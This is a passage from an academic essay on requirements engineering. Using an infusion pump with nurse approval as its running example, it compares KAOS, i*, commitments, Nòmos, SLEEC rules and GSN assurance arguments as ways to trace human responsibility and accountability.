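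The KAOS sense of "can" also takes little account of an agent's workload. A nurse with twelve patients has twelve screens on her list of monitored variables, whether or not she has time to look at them. Realizability concerns one goal at a time, so an analyst might find separately that she can reach bed 4 and bed 5 within a minute of an alarm, without noticing that both alarms may sound at once. The rule that all her runs must satisfy all her goals would expose the conflict if the model includes where she has to stand.

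Shared decisions fit awkwardly too. If two nurses must approve a change together, neither can control the variable Approved alone, so the analyst splits it into one variable for each nurse. Each nurse then has her own goal, and their joint decision stays one level up as a goal that no single agent is responsible for.

### Who relies on whom

Analysts using i* start from the people and organisations involved. In *Security and Privacy Requirements Analysis within a Social Setting*, Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos distinguish three kinds of actor. A *role* is an abstract set of expectations and responsibilities, such as approving dose changes. An *agent* is a concrete person, organisation or machine with particular abilities. A *position* is a set of roles that one agent takes on together. The position of night nurse on ward 3, for example, might combine approving dose changes, watching for alarms and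 informing families. Dalpiaz and colleagues left positions out of iStar 2.0, though analysts can still mark one role as part of another.

A *dependency* connects a *depender*, who wants something (the *dependum*), to a *dependee*, who is supposed to provide it. Yu explains in *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* that an actor that depends on others can achieve what it could not achieve alone, but becomes vulnerable if they don't deliver. He marks dependencies as open, committed or critical according to how much is at stake.

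The type of dependum determines how much freedom the dependee has. If it is a goal, the dependee chooses how to achieve it. If it is a task, the dependee follows a prescribed procedure. If it is a resource, the dependee only has to make it available. In his meeting scheduler example, Yu models a participant's agreement to a date as a resource, because the participant only has to give or refuse it, and somebody else has to find another date if they refuse.

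This distinction is useful for human oversight. If an analyst draws the nurse's approval as a resource that the pump needs, her part is to supply approvals, and someone else has to work out a better dose. If the hospital depends on her for the *goal* that someone who understands each large change decides on it, she may call a doctor, ask for more information or propose another dose. Two hospitals with the same pump could differ in which of these roles they expect the nurse to take.

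Here is part of the network around the pump:

| Depender | Dependum | Dependee |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Safe treatment (goal) | Hospital |
| Hospital | Someone who understands each large change decides on it (goal) | Nurse |
| Nurse | A truthful reason for each proposal (resource) | Pump |
| Nurse | Enough time to read, and freedom to refuse (goal) | Hospital |
| Pump | Correct software for generating reasons (resource) | Manufacturer |

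If the manufacturer sends out an update that shortens every explanation on the pump to one line, the nurse can no longer understand what she approves, the hospital's goal fails, and the patient bears the risk. Liu and colleagues trace failures upwards in the same way in a health information system, where an insurer's misuse of data affects a patient's privacy through a hospital program, a home computer and a handheld device.

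In the KAOS proof, an unendorsed change led an investigator to assumption A, which is about the nurse. The proof doesn't mention the manufacturer, so an investigator who stopped there might well conclude that the nurse had been careless. An investigator using the i* network would also ask what she was relying on. KAOS analysts have part of this information, since their lists show that the nurse monitors an explanation that the pump controls, but they have no record of who wanted the explanation or who suffers without it.

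Yu's example also shows that dependencies on people can remain after a task is automated. Once software schedules the meetings, the organiser no longer has to collect people's dates, but still depends on them to attend, because the organiser, not the software, has a stake in the meeting. Similarly, the hospital can have the pump calculate doses and still depend on a nurse's judgement.

However, a dependency link can omit the assumptions behind it. Lockerbie, Maiden and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the Impact of Software Requirements on System-Wide Goals*, had used i* on four air traffic management systems and found that analysts relied on many assumptions that its links left out. They added explicit arguments to the links, in which a requirement on one system can appear as an assumption on which another depends. On the ward, the nurse might assume that the pump shows its reasons in full,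 while its designers assume that she will look up whatever they omitted, and the arrow from nurse to pump would not show this mismatch.

### Assignment, duty and blame

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant that a design relies on an agent for something. The word has at least two other meanings. It can mean that a person has a *duty* to somebody, who is wronged if the person doesn't fulfill it, or that it is fair to *blame* a person for what happened.

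An agent can have an assignment without having a duty to anyone. For example, if the sensor slips during the night, the screen may show a normal rate, and the patient may be harmed because the nurse lets the pump run. KAOS analysts assigned accuracy to the sensor, and it failed, but blaming it is pointless because a sensor has no duties. The nurse had both an assignment and a duty to the patient. She fulfilled both, so nobody can fairly blame her.

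Suppose the manufacturer had known for months that these sensors slip and had told no one. The manufacturer may have no assignment in the goal model, because it does nothing while the pump is running. Yet it had a duty to warn the hospital, and its managers are the most likely candidates for blame.

A breach of duty doesn't always justify blame either. If the nurse had promised to check on the patient at three but was resuscitating someone else then, she broke her promise, and hardly anyone would blame her.

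### The objection from social commitments

Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, argue that KAOS covers only assignment. A KAOS model has a single goal tree, whose goals do not belong to particular stakeholders. Its agents may be people or programs, and a "responsibility" is a constraint that a designer builds into one of them. It is therefore meaningless to ask to whom the system is accountable. Their example is that a patient can sue a surgeon or a hospital but not an operating table.

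In *Social Dependence Relationships in Requirements Engineering* (2020), Mylopoulos, Amyot and colleagues, who include an early contributor to i*, prefer that notation because it includes stakeholders and the relations between them. But they deny that a dependency makes anyone accountable. A meeting organiser depends on a participant to attend, but the participant doesn't necessarily have to answer for staying away. They give the example of a beggar who depends on passersby for money. Some give, but none has promised her anything and she has no right to expect it.

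Chopra and Singh's alternative is the *commitment*, which they write as

C(*debtor*, *creditor*, *antecedent*, *consequent*)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. In one example, a physician called Alessia has committed to answering appointment requests with a list of free times.

1. Her patient Bianca asks for an appointment, so Alessia now owes her the list unconditionally.
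2. Alessia offers 14:00 and 16:00. By doing so, she commits to confirming whichever time Bianca commits to.
3. Bianca chooses 14:00, which commits her to being there.
4. Alessia confirms, and each is now committed to the other.

If Alessia doesn't turn up, Bianca has a complaint against her in particular. For the pump, an analyst could write:

- C(hospital, patient, the pump proposes a large change, a nurse decides on it before it takes effect)
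- C(manufacturer, hospital, the manufacturer discovers a fault, it warns the hospital within a day)

The first commitment has nearly the same content as requirement R, that the pump carries out large changes only after approval. But R is only a rule about the order of events, and Chopra and Singh object to such rules because nobody is accountable for them. If a large change precedes its approval, R has been broken, but R doesn't determine whether the nurse was too slow, the pump too fast or the hospital too short of staff. Under the commitment, the patient can hold the hospital accountable, and the hospital may then have its own complaint against the manufacturer.

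It also matters who can excuse a failure. Chopra and Singh observe that if a buyer on eBay persuades the company to give her more time to pay, the seller has no recourse within eBay's system. Likewise, if nurses answer only to the hospital, a manager can excuse a missing approval without the patient having any say. If the patient is the creditor, meaning the person to whom the obligation is owed, the hospital cannot release itself from that obligation.

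In a later paper, *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh (2014) concede that established requirements methods support traceability, meaning that people can find out who did something, but say that these methods don't support one party calling another to account. The pump's log, for example, can list every nurse who approved a change without giving any patient the standing to question the change. In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, they therefore treat accountability as a kind of requirement in itself, in which one party is accountable to another for a conditional expectation.

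I find the objection convincing where the parties are independent of each other, but less so within a single ward. Chopra and Singh accept that KAOS works for designing a technical system in a cooperative setting. Nurses on one ward share an employer and usually an aim, so a single tree may describe their work well enough. The patient and the manufacturer do not belong to the hospital, and for them it matters a great deal which party has which goal.

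Fabiano Dalpiaz and John Mylopoulos, from the i* side, seem to have agreed. They joined Chopra and Singh in *Protos* (2014), a requirements method in which people may pursue any goals they like as long as they keep their commitments. They demonstrate it on the London ambulance case. When crews took a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen, an analyst using this approach would probably ask what they had promised and to whom before treating the swap as an obstacle to remove.

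Chopra and Singh, however, exclude beliefs, goals and intentions from their specifications, on the grounds that nobody could check whether people comply with a rule about them. A nurse can commit to answering two questions about a dose before approving it, but an analyst who follows their principles could not require her to understand the dose. The analyst would have to remove the word "informed" from the pump's norm or replace it with something observable.

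### Duties that nobody agreed to

In Chopra and Singh's account, debtors bind themselves by communicating. But the patient may have arrived at the hospital unconscious and may never have communicated with the manufacturer. The law can still give the patient rights against both the hospital and the manufacturer.

In *Nòmos*, Ingolfo, Mylopoulos and colleagues extend i* to cover such rights. They point out that goal models assume agents do what they can to achieve the goals, while laws must also cover people who would rather not cooperate. Nòmos uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's classification of legal relations into four pairs. Each pair describes one relation from two sides, so the model represents it as a single element with a *holder* and a *counterparty*.

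| Holder has a | Counterparty has a | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The patient is entitled to have a nurse decide on large changes, and the hospital must see that one does |
| Privilege | No-claim | The nurse may refuse a proposal, and her manager is not entitled to her approval |
| Power | Liability | An inspector can order the hospital to stop using the pump |
| Immunity | Disability | The manager cannot take away the nurse's right to refuse |

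With these pairs, an analyst can state more exactly what F, the assumption that nurses are free to refuse, means. A privilege means that the nurse has no duty to approve. It offers little protection if the manager can abolish it, so she also needs the immunity. Even with both, she may not *feel* free to refuse when the manager who decides on next month's shifts is standing beside her.

An analyst can also use powers to express that an actor *may* face consequences, the part of Bovens's definition of accountability that no KAOS goal fully captured. Mylopoulos and colleagues describe a contract language, Symboleo, in which a seller has the power to end a contract if the buyer doesn't pay on time, but can choose not to use it. An analyst could similarly give a military tribunal a power to punish that it would still have after deciding to be lenient.

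Nòmos also makes it harder to lose a goal through careless editing. In a model of a health information system, Ingolfo and colleagues give patients a claim against the authority that processes their data. To respect this claim, the authority acquires the goal of asking for authorisation before it broadcasts a record. They call this a *compliance goal*. Stakeholders may drop *strategic goals*, such as updating the database, when they no longer need them, but engineers must assess the effect on compliance before they drop a compliance goal. If the pump's goal of informed approval realised a patient's legal claim, an engineer could no longer delete the word "informed" to make the model consistent without first making that assessment.

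*Engineering Law-Compliant Requirements* (Siena, 2010) defines compliance as a set of properties of the graph, which a program can verify. This check is useful for finding duties that the modeller has overlooked, but a graph in which the hospital has a goal for each of its duties doesn't prove that the hospital performs any of them. It also isn't always obvious whether a goal fulfils a duty. Ingolfo and colleagues propose that stakeholders debate such questions and try to agree on an answer.

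*Nòmos 3* (Ingolfo, Jureta and colleagues, 2014), a later version, distinguishes social roles, such as "nurse", from legal ones, such as "deployer" of a high-risk system, which the EU's AI Act creates. The distinction helps because a hospital may acquire a deployer's duties just by using the pump, even if nobody on the ward knows the term.

All of this concerns legal rights. If a country passed a law letting pumps change doses without asking anyone, a Nòmos model of its hospitals would include no patient claim to a human decision. Someone who thinks patients are morally entitled to human decisions could still add the claim, but would have to defend it without citing a statute.

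### Looking for the person in the tracing condition

To satisfy the tracing condition, a person need only be "in a position to" understand the system and the moral reactions it may provoke. With the notations in this section, an analyst could have a program search a model of the ward for somebody who:

- can monitor the pump's explanations and control the approval;
- occupies a position that comes with training and the right to refuse;
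- has a duty to answer to the patient or the hospital for large changes.

This covers much of what it means to be in such a position. If the search finds nobody, either the model is incomplete or the hospital has a serious problem, and it is better to learn this before an accident. KAOS provides the test of capacity, i* provides the position, and commitments or Nòmos provide the duty.

A successful search proves much less. It might return the night-shift nurse who never learned how the pump arrives at its proposals, because the model records that the hospital provides training but not what she learned from it. A commitment under her name is some evidence that she expects to be questioned if things go wrong, but it doesn't establish whether blaming her would be fair. That depends on things like how tired she was, what she could reasonably have suspected and who had put her on that shift.

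The search may also stop too early, because actors in i* can be organisations, as can debtors and the holders of legal duties. This works for lawsuits, since a company can pay damages, but the tracing condition requires a human being, and the chain of dependencies from the patient ends at "manufacturer". The analyst would have to look inside the company, and might find that one team wrote the software that generates the explanations, another chose the sensor, and nobody understands how the two behave together. The pump could then fail the tracing condition even though every duty in the model has a bearer.

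## Norms, exceptions and rule languages

The pump's norm of informed approval is in the middle of the hospital's values hierarchy. KAOS treats it as a set of histories, which works for a simple obligation. But hospitals also use norms to permit actions, allow exceptions and specify what must happen after someone breaks a rule. Goal models handle these uses less well.

If a nurse may refuse any proposal, a history complies whether or not she ever refuses one, so the permission excludes no history. An exception for emergencies can go into the goal's condition, but the analyst has to rewrite the goal and check its refinement again for every new exception. After a breach, nothing anybody does can return a history to the set of compliant histories. A hospital that tells the family about an unapproved change therefore violates the goal as much as one that hides it.

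### SLEEC rules

Researchers have designed rule languages largely to handle exceptions. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules as a way to turn broad principles into instructions for a robot. In their running example, a care-home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the resident is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. If an undressed resident is highly distressed, however, the robot should open them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues analyse this example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023).

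The formal version of the language has a few keywords, which Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, explain. *When* introduces a trigger, which is an event plus any conditions on *measures*, the values that the system can read at any time. *Then* introduces the response, and *within* sets its time limit. *Unless* introduces a defeater, a circumstance that cancels the response and may put another in its place. *Otherwise* introduces a fallback in case the time limit passes without the response. With an exception for emergencies, the pump norm could look like this:

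```
when ChangeWaiting and changeIsLarge and (not nurseApproved)
then not ExecuteChange within 1 minutes
unless (medicalEmergency and noNurseInReach)
then ExecuteChange within 1 minutes
```

The pump raises the event ChangeWaiting every minute while a proposed change is pending. If the change is large and nobody has approved it, the pump may not carry it out during the next minute. If there is an emergency and no nurse is within reach, the pump must carry it out. The repetition is clumsy, but a ban in this language lasts for a fixed time, so the pump has to renew it every minute until a nurse approves the change. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) adds words such as "until" and "before", which would allow a more direct version. In both versions nurseApproved records a button press, so the word "informed" is again left out.

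"Unless" can be formalized with ordinary conditionals. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents software that turns each defeater, or "unless" clause, into a condition of its rule before checking the rules. "Open the curtains on request unless the user is underdressed" becomes "if the user asks and is not underdressed, open the curtains". Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. Quine in reading "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which is equivalent to "A or B", so "the pump waits for a nurse unless there is an emergency" means the same as "there is an emergency unless the pump waits for a nurse". Adding "in which case" makes the order matter again, but the result is still a pair of ordinary conditionals. In an emergency, then, the duty to wait for a nurse doesn't apply, rather than being overridden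 by a stronger duty, and the rule doesn't record anything the patient has lost.

Stacked exceptions cause a worse problem, because researchers interpret them differently. Feng, Marsso and colleagues reproduce a rule for DAISY, a robot that assesses hospital patients. The robot must not examine patients of a certain religion unless the patient directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. Suppose such a patient arrives unconscious, so there is an emergency but the patient has given no direction. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, let the outermost exception that is true decide, so the emergency lifts the ban. In Mirani and colleagues' translation, the second exception counts only if the first is also true, so the ban stands. The people who wrote the rule almost certainly wanted the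 first result, but their wording fits both readings. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces "unless" with an explicit chain of "if", "then" and "else" to avoid such ambiguity.

### Checking a set of rules

LEGOS-SLEEC, a University of Toronto tool, translates rules into first-order logic and checks them for five kinds of defect (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, *LEGOS-SLEEC*, 2025).

| Defect | Meaning | Possible example on the ward |
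|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | The rule can never apply without a breach of some rule | The pump must sound an alarm at every proposal and keep silent for an hour after one |
| Situational conflict | The rule leads to a breach in some situations | A ban on dose changes is still running when an urgent change falls due |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would allow nothing new | One rule requires a log entry within a minute, another the same entry within an hour |
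| Over-restrictiveness | The rules make a desired behaviour impossible | Nurses can never refuse a proposal |
| Insufficiency | The rules still allow an undesired behaviour | Thirty small increases double a dose overnight |

The last two require somebody to write down the desired or undesired behaviour first. In nine case studies, teams that included ethicists, lawyers and psychologists wrote 233 rules, and Feng and colleagues report 62 issues in those rules.

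One of Calinescu and colleagues' examples is a care robot that calls for help within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. To respect autonomy, its designers chose assent as a *proxy*, something the robot can detect that stands for the principle. If the person does not assent, the robot may not call during those four minutes. But an unconscious person can't assent, and the analysis showed that the robot could not call for help when someone had fallen and did not respond. The repair limits the ban to responsive people, so the robot needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. The check found the problem because somebody had listed helping unresponsive people as a behaviour that must remain possible.

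A hospital could use the same check to express part of a permission. It would enter "a nurse refuses a large change" as a behaviour that must remain possible. If a manager later added a rule against refusals, the tool would report the rules as too restrictive. But the check only requires that one refusal be possible, so a rule that let nurses refuse only on Sundays would pass.

### Duties that follow a breach

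Logicians express norms in deontic logic, which adds an operator O. The formula O*w* means that *w* ought to be the case, and *w* is permitted when there is no duty to the contrary. Analysts can then separate a duty not to act, O¬*w*, from the mere absence of a duty to act, ¬O*w*. Mirani and colleagues also stress this difference, and give their robot a separate action called do_not_open_window to mark it. Deontic logic can also describe a breach, O*w* ∧ ¬*w*, without contradiction, whereas in KAOS it is a contradiction to assert a goal together with its violation.

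The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the standard version has difficulty representing duties that arise when another duty is breached. To adapt his puzzle to the pump, let *w* mean that the pump waits for approval and *d* that it calls a doctor.

1. The pump ought to wait: O*w*.
2. It ought to be that if the pump waits, it does not call a doctor: O(*w* → ¬*d*).
3. If the pump does not wait, it ought to call a doctor: ¬*w* → O*d*.
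4. The pump does not wait: ¬*w*.

Lines 1 and 2 yield O¬*d*, and lines 3 and 4 yield O*d*. Standard deontic logic excludes contradictory duties, so it makes a sensible set of instructions inconsistent. Writing line 3 as O(¬*w* → *d*) removes the contradiction, but line 1 already implies that formula, and it also implies O(¬*w* → *p*) for any statement *p*, even one unrelated to the pump.

The problem arises because duties are defined by what happens in ideal worlds. The pump waits in all of those worlds, so the definition doesn't determine what it should do if it fails to wait. Later logicians introduced conditional duties, which depend on what happens in the best of the worlds where the breach has already occurred.

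LEGOS-SLEEC has a version of the same problem. If the hospital writes a separate rule that applies only after another rule is breached, the new rule never applies in any accepted behaviour, because accepted behaviours respect every rule. That makes it a vacuous conflict by definition, so the tool would count a reasonable rule about making amends as defective.

An *otherwise* clause avoids this by putting both duties into one rule:

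```
when EmergencyChangeMade
then ReviewRecorded within 15 minutes
otherwise CallDoctor within 5 minutes
```

The duties don't collide, because the second begins only when the time for the first has run out. But under Feng, Townsend and colleagues' definition, the system fulfils the whole rule if it fulfils either duty. Suppose the pump makes 20 emergency changes in a year. If the nurses miss all 20 reviews and the pump calls a doctor every time, the ward has complied as fully as one where nurses reviewed every change. Anyone interested in accountability would want to tell the two wards apart. Mirani and colleagues equate "otherwise" with duties after a breach, and list the absence of "otherwise" among the limitations of their own tool.

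Troquard and colleagues prefer not to use specialised logics of norms. In their translation, "the robot has an obligation to open the curtains" is an ordinary true-or-false statement, and widely available software can work out which obligations follow from a rule and the robot's observations. They accept that specialised logics are valuable for more complex norms. Their choice seems sensible for the curtains, but a hospital that cares about what happens after a breach probably has a more complex norm.

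### Normative goals for a body sensor network

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) try to link rules to a goal model and to the values that led people to write them. The rules considered so far have neither link. Their case is a network of wearable sensors that tracks a patient's vital signs, detects emergencies, and adapts when the patient's condition or consent changes.

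Their model has functional goals, such as monitoring vital signs, and adaptation goals, which describe how the system adjusts itself, for instance by switching from full to partial tracking. It also has *normative goals*, which capture the ethical and social properties that the system should respect. A normative goal has twelve attributes. This is how they describe the goal "Vital Signs Consent":

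| Attribute | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Vital Signs Consent |
| Type | Achieve |
| Source | Health and data-protection regulations, medical ethics |
| Class | Ethical, legal, social |
| Normative principle | Autonomy |
| Proxy | Assent or consent |
| Added value | More autonomy, less intrusion on privacy |
| Condition | The patient knows the purpose and protocol, and consents to full tracking |
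| Event | The system has obtained consent to full tracking |
| Context event | The system meets the user |
| Definition | Monitor only what the patient has authorised |
| Formal definition | A formula about authorised sensors |

Software turns the goals into SLEEC statements by filling in templates. An Achieve goal becomes "when *context event* and *condition* then *event*". A Maintain goal becomes a behaviour that must remain possible. This is much weaker than in KAOS, where a Maintain goal's condition must hold at every moment. Each task, a concrete thing the system does to meet its goals, becomes a group of rules that start it, give it a time limit and record its completion or failure. A further rule forbids the task when an obstacle occurs.

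LEGOS-SLEEC then found a situational conflict. A patient's new consent profile, which allows only partial tracking, takes effect while the system is monitoring the patient outdoors. One rule requires outdoor tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of starting, but another forbids it once the new profile applies.

Two requirements experts and the engineer of the sensor system met to resolve this. The engineer objected that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed that the system would anonymise the data and transmit them differently, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of profile. The sensors therefore keep tracking a patient whose consent no longer covers it, although the definition of "Vital Signs Consent" limits monitoring to what the patient has authorised. No patient took part in the meeting, though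 some might accept anonymised data as a fair compromise.

This single case is good evidence that the translation is feasible and that it can reveal a conflict the system's own engineer takes seriously. It does not show how many conflicts the method misses, or whether a careful reader would have found this one without it. The scenarios also came from earlier work on the same sensor network, so the team started with a familiar problem. Silva Junior and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and plan larger studies.

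### Replacing the word "autonomy"

A normative goal looks like a formal link between a value and a rule. One way to test this is to replace "autonomy" with "profit" in the attribute for the principle and change nothing else.

1. The template for an Achieve goal uses only the context event, the condition and the event.
2. None of these has changed, so the software produces the same rule as before.
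3. The other goals and tasks have not changed either, so the checker receives exactly the same rules.
4. It therefore reports the same conflicts and the same redundancies.

The new consent profile still conflicts with outdoor tracking, whatever the principle field contains, even if it is empty. The only attribute that affects the check is the type, which selects the template. The proxy, the legal source and even the formal definition have no effect. The formal definition appears to contain a mistake. It forbids the use of unauthorised sensors only if the patient's consent status is "full", so it does not restrict monitoring of a patient who has consented to partial tracking. The checker cannot detect this because the templates do not use the formal definition.

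The checker treats the names of events only as symbols. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a low battery triggers two rules, one to mute notifications and one to send the user a warning. Existing tools missed the conflict because nobody had entered that muting prevents warnings. The team now has a language model suggest such relations and asks people to filter them, so renaming an event could change a result. But the suggestions concern what the system can do rather than the values it serves.

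A value does affect the check once somebody translates it into behaviour. An older rule file for the same sensors, *BSN (Body Sensor Network)* in the Normative Requirements Repository, has a comment that autonomy means being able to keep one's location private outdoors. Below it is a formal statement that hiding the location away from home must remain possible. Deleting the comment would make no difference, but without the formal statement the tool would not flag rules that always reveal the location. The file also contains a threshold called autonomyConcern. Patients who want to stop the tracking can do so easily unless their risk level exceeds this threshold. Changing the number could therefore change how much freedom a patient has, even though renaming the constant throughout the file would have no effect.

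The label is still useful for traceability. An engineer with a conflict report can trace the rule to its task, then to its goal, and then to the word "autonomy", and a search could list every goal filed under that word. But the model contains no condition under which the consent rule serves autonomy, so it provides no basis for rejecting the same rule if it were filed under "profit". Rejecting it would require a premise connecting the rule to the value, and none of the twelve attributes supplies one that the checker can use.

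### Scoring the labels

Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026) calculate with the labels in *HM-Req*. They designed a restricted form of English for requirements that involve monitoring people, such as tracking factory workers by GPS in dangerous areas. Of 84 requirements from datasets not used to design it, the language could express 66 fully, 15 partly and 3 not at all.

Each stakeholder in a requirement then attaches a value to it and explains the choice in a sentence. The values come from a list of 56 by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them on a two-dimensional map with compatible values close together and opposed ones far apart. A dashboard measures the distance between two people's values and scales it to a conflict score between 0 and 1. In the factory example, the worker chooses freedom, the manager authority and the product owner health. The worker and the manager get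 a score of 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores, and the manager and the product owner get about 0.27.

The HM-Req score depends only on the values, not on the requirement, so freedom and authority would still score 0.55 if the system only counted people at the factory gate. Since the body-sensor results depend only on the rules, neither method tests whether a particular rule serves a particular value.

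Pfister and colleagues describe the score as a naive baseline for deciding what to discuss first, and warn that a low score is no evidence that people agree. They lacked Schwartz's underlying data, so they measured distances on the map instead. They also left values out of the requirements language to keep it simple. In their survey of 17 researchers and engineers, 16 thought the dashboard quite or extremely likely to make conflicts easier to detect. The respondents had only seen screenshots and tried an online version, not used the dashboard on a project, so their answers are evidence of what they expected.

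### Finding and contesting a rule

A defender of value labels can reply that the word "autonomy" is there to help people find the rules made in its name and object to them, so it doesn't need to play a part in the logic. The factory example shows how this could happen. In *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pfister, Vierhauser and colleagues (2025) want engineers to record which values relate to each monitoring requirement. They imagine that a worker might value being able to withdraw consent to monitoring. One requirement is that the system *always* notifies anyone who enters a dangerous area, and they point out that "always" prevents workers from opting out of tracking. A worker who followed the link from that value to the requirement would see the word "always" and could ask whether a warning at the boundary requires the system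 to track everyone's location all day.

The reply is good, and a participant in the HM-Req survey suggested a useful addition, a way to record that people have accepted a conflict and why. But it depends on people labelling rules completely and honestly. A rule that restricts autonomy but is labelled only "safety" won't appear in a search for autonomy, and the checker won't report the missing label. The Normative Requirements Repository sets a better example with a rule that keeps sensors tracking a sleeping patient despite some discomfort. The rule's impact column begins with "-A", presumably to record the patient's loss of autonomy. The repository says the sensor rules were written by two engineers and two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also had expertise in law, but it lists no patients, who would have the most reason to object.

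## Claims, evidence and defeaters in argument notations

The rule checker gives the same results whether an engineer files a rule under autonomy or under profit, because the model doesn't record why the rule serves either. Safety engineers developed argument notations because they have to give reasons to regulators. Goals in GSN are claims to believe, such as "the pump waits for approval", rather than states to bring about, as in KAOS. This helps with values because a hospital that can't deduce responsibility from its norms may still have good reasons to believe that people on the ward are responsible. But an arrow between two claims records only that its author thinks one supports the other, so how far the argument can be trusted depends heavily on who looks for objections.

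### The pump's top step in GSN

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six elements, used here to set out the step from the pump's norms to human responsibility.

| Element | What it contains | In the pump's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (top) | A claim | People are responsible for the treatment that the pump gives |
| Strategy | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue from control before each large change and answerability after it |
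| Goals (supporting) | Further claims | No large change happens without a nurse's informed approval; the hospital can find out who approved a change and question them |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Test report on the approval lock; interviews with nurses; audit of the log |
| Context | A definition, or information that limits a claim | "Large" means more than a fifth of the current dose |
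| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Nurses are free to refuse |
| Justification | The author's rationale for a claim or strategy | People are responsible for what they knowingly approve and must answer for |

Two kinds of link connect the elements. *SupportedBy* leads from a goal to the strategy, goals or evidence beneath it. *InContextOf* attaches a context, assumption or justification to a goal or strategy. An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The links must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

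The justification in the table is the bridging premise, which an ordinary values hierarchy leaves implicit in an arrow. GSN gives this premise its own box, but its rules don't let an author link supporting goals or evidence to a justification, as they do for a goal. To defend the moral premise, an author has to turn it into a goal or write a separate *confidence argument* and refer to it with a small black square on a link.

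The standard illustrates confidence arguments with an imaginary insulin pump. One doubt is that patients may have altered their pumps, so that the design documents no longer describe them. The reply is that nobody has reported any tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. A hospital could defend its moral premise in the same two ways, by showing that people had searched for counterexamples without success and that the conclusion would still hold if the premise were slightly wrong. The first defence fails because the thirty small increases that doubled a dose overnight are a counterexample, since nobody approved the total.

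### Toulmin's warrants

According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, both KAOS and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin strongly influenced the early development of GSN. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin objected that formal logic was a poor model of how people argue in fields like law. In one example, he starts from the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda (the *data*) and concludes that Harry is presumably a British subject (the *claim*). The *warrant* for this step is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and the relevant statutes provide *backing* for the warrant. "Presumably" is a *qualifier*. A *rebuttal* is an exception to the warrant, for instance that both of Harry's parents were aliens.

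In Toulmin's terms, the bridging premise is a warrant. His version is easier to defend than the one KAOS needs because it comes with a qualifier ("presumably") and a rebuttal ("unless the nurse was not free to refuse"). Core GSN has no element for either. Authors can write them into the text of a box, and since 2021 an extension to the standard has also let them draw objections.

The London consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a simpler related notation with the three elements in its name. An argument node explains why evidence or lower claims support a higher claim. Authors can add a *side-claim* that states when this step is valid, and support it like any other claim. A moral premise therefore fits more naturally into CAE than into a GSN justification. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes claim trees, as a simplified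 version of GSN.

### Support that new facts can cancel

Entailment is *monotonic*: if N entails V, then N together with any further fact X still entails V. One conceivable case in which the norm holds but people are not responsible is therefore enough to refute the entailment. *Defeasible* support can be lost when we learn more. The norm can be a good reason to believe that people are responsible until we learn about the thirty small increases, and accepting the conclusion before then was not a logical error.

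Defeasible argument suits the step from norm to value. Van de Poel asks whether norms are an appropriate and sufficient response to a value in a particular context. People usually answer with ordinary circumstances in mind, and they can't list every circumstance that would change their answer. A defeasible argument lets the hospital act on its best current view and gives critics a clear way to change it.

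GSN's official definition of support seems stricter than the way the notation is used in practice. In the standard, linking two lower goals to a higher one asserts that their truth is "sufficient to establish" the higher one, which sounds very much like entailment. However, *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses the same notation to give what it calls defeasible reasons for believing a claim.

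Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a framework called Assurance 2.0, prefer deductive steps wherever possible. The hospital could make its step deductively valid by adding the side-claim that *nothing else on the ward undermines responsibility*. All the doubt about the step then becomes doubt about the side-claim. The conclusion is no more certain than before, but a reader might assume the step is safe because it is valid.

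Defeasible support also has no built-in test of relevance. An author can draw an arrow from "the pump is green" to "people are responsible for the treatment" without breaking any rule of GSN. The notation relies on attentive readers to question what the colour has to do with responsibility.

### PRAISE

Porter and colleagues offer the most developed use of GSN for ethics as a whole. They illustrate their reusable pattern, PRAISE, with an imaginary robo-taxi service. Its top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. A context node defines this to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in the intended context".

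The definition comes from the social contract tradition, especially the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The word "reasonably" matters because people can reject a robo-taxi for bad reasons, or can have excellent reasons to reject it and never complain. A satisfaction survey therefore would not settle the claim.

Four main modules support the top claim:

- *Beneficence*: each group that is supposed to benefit does so, or can realistically expect to.
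- *Non-maleficence*: the system causes no unjustified harm, including harm to privacy or mental health.
- *Autonomy*: the system places no undue constraint on people's ability to live by their own reasons.
- *Justice*: the benefits, remaining risks and constraints fall equitably on the different groups.

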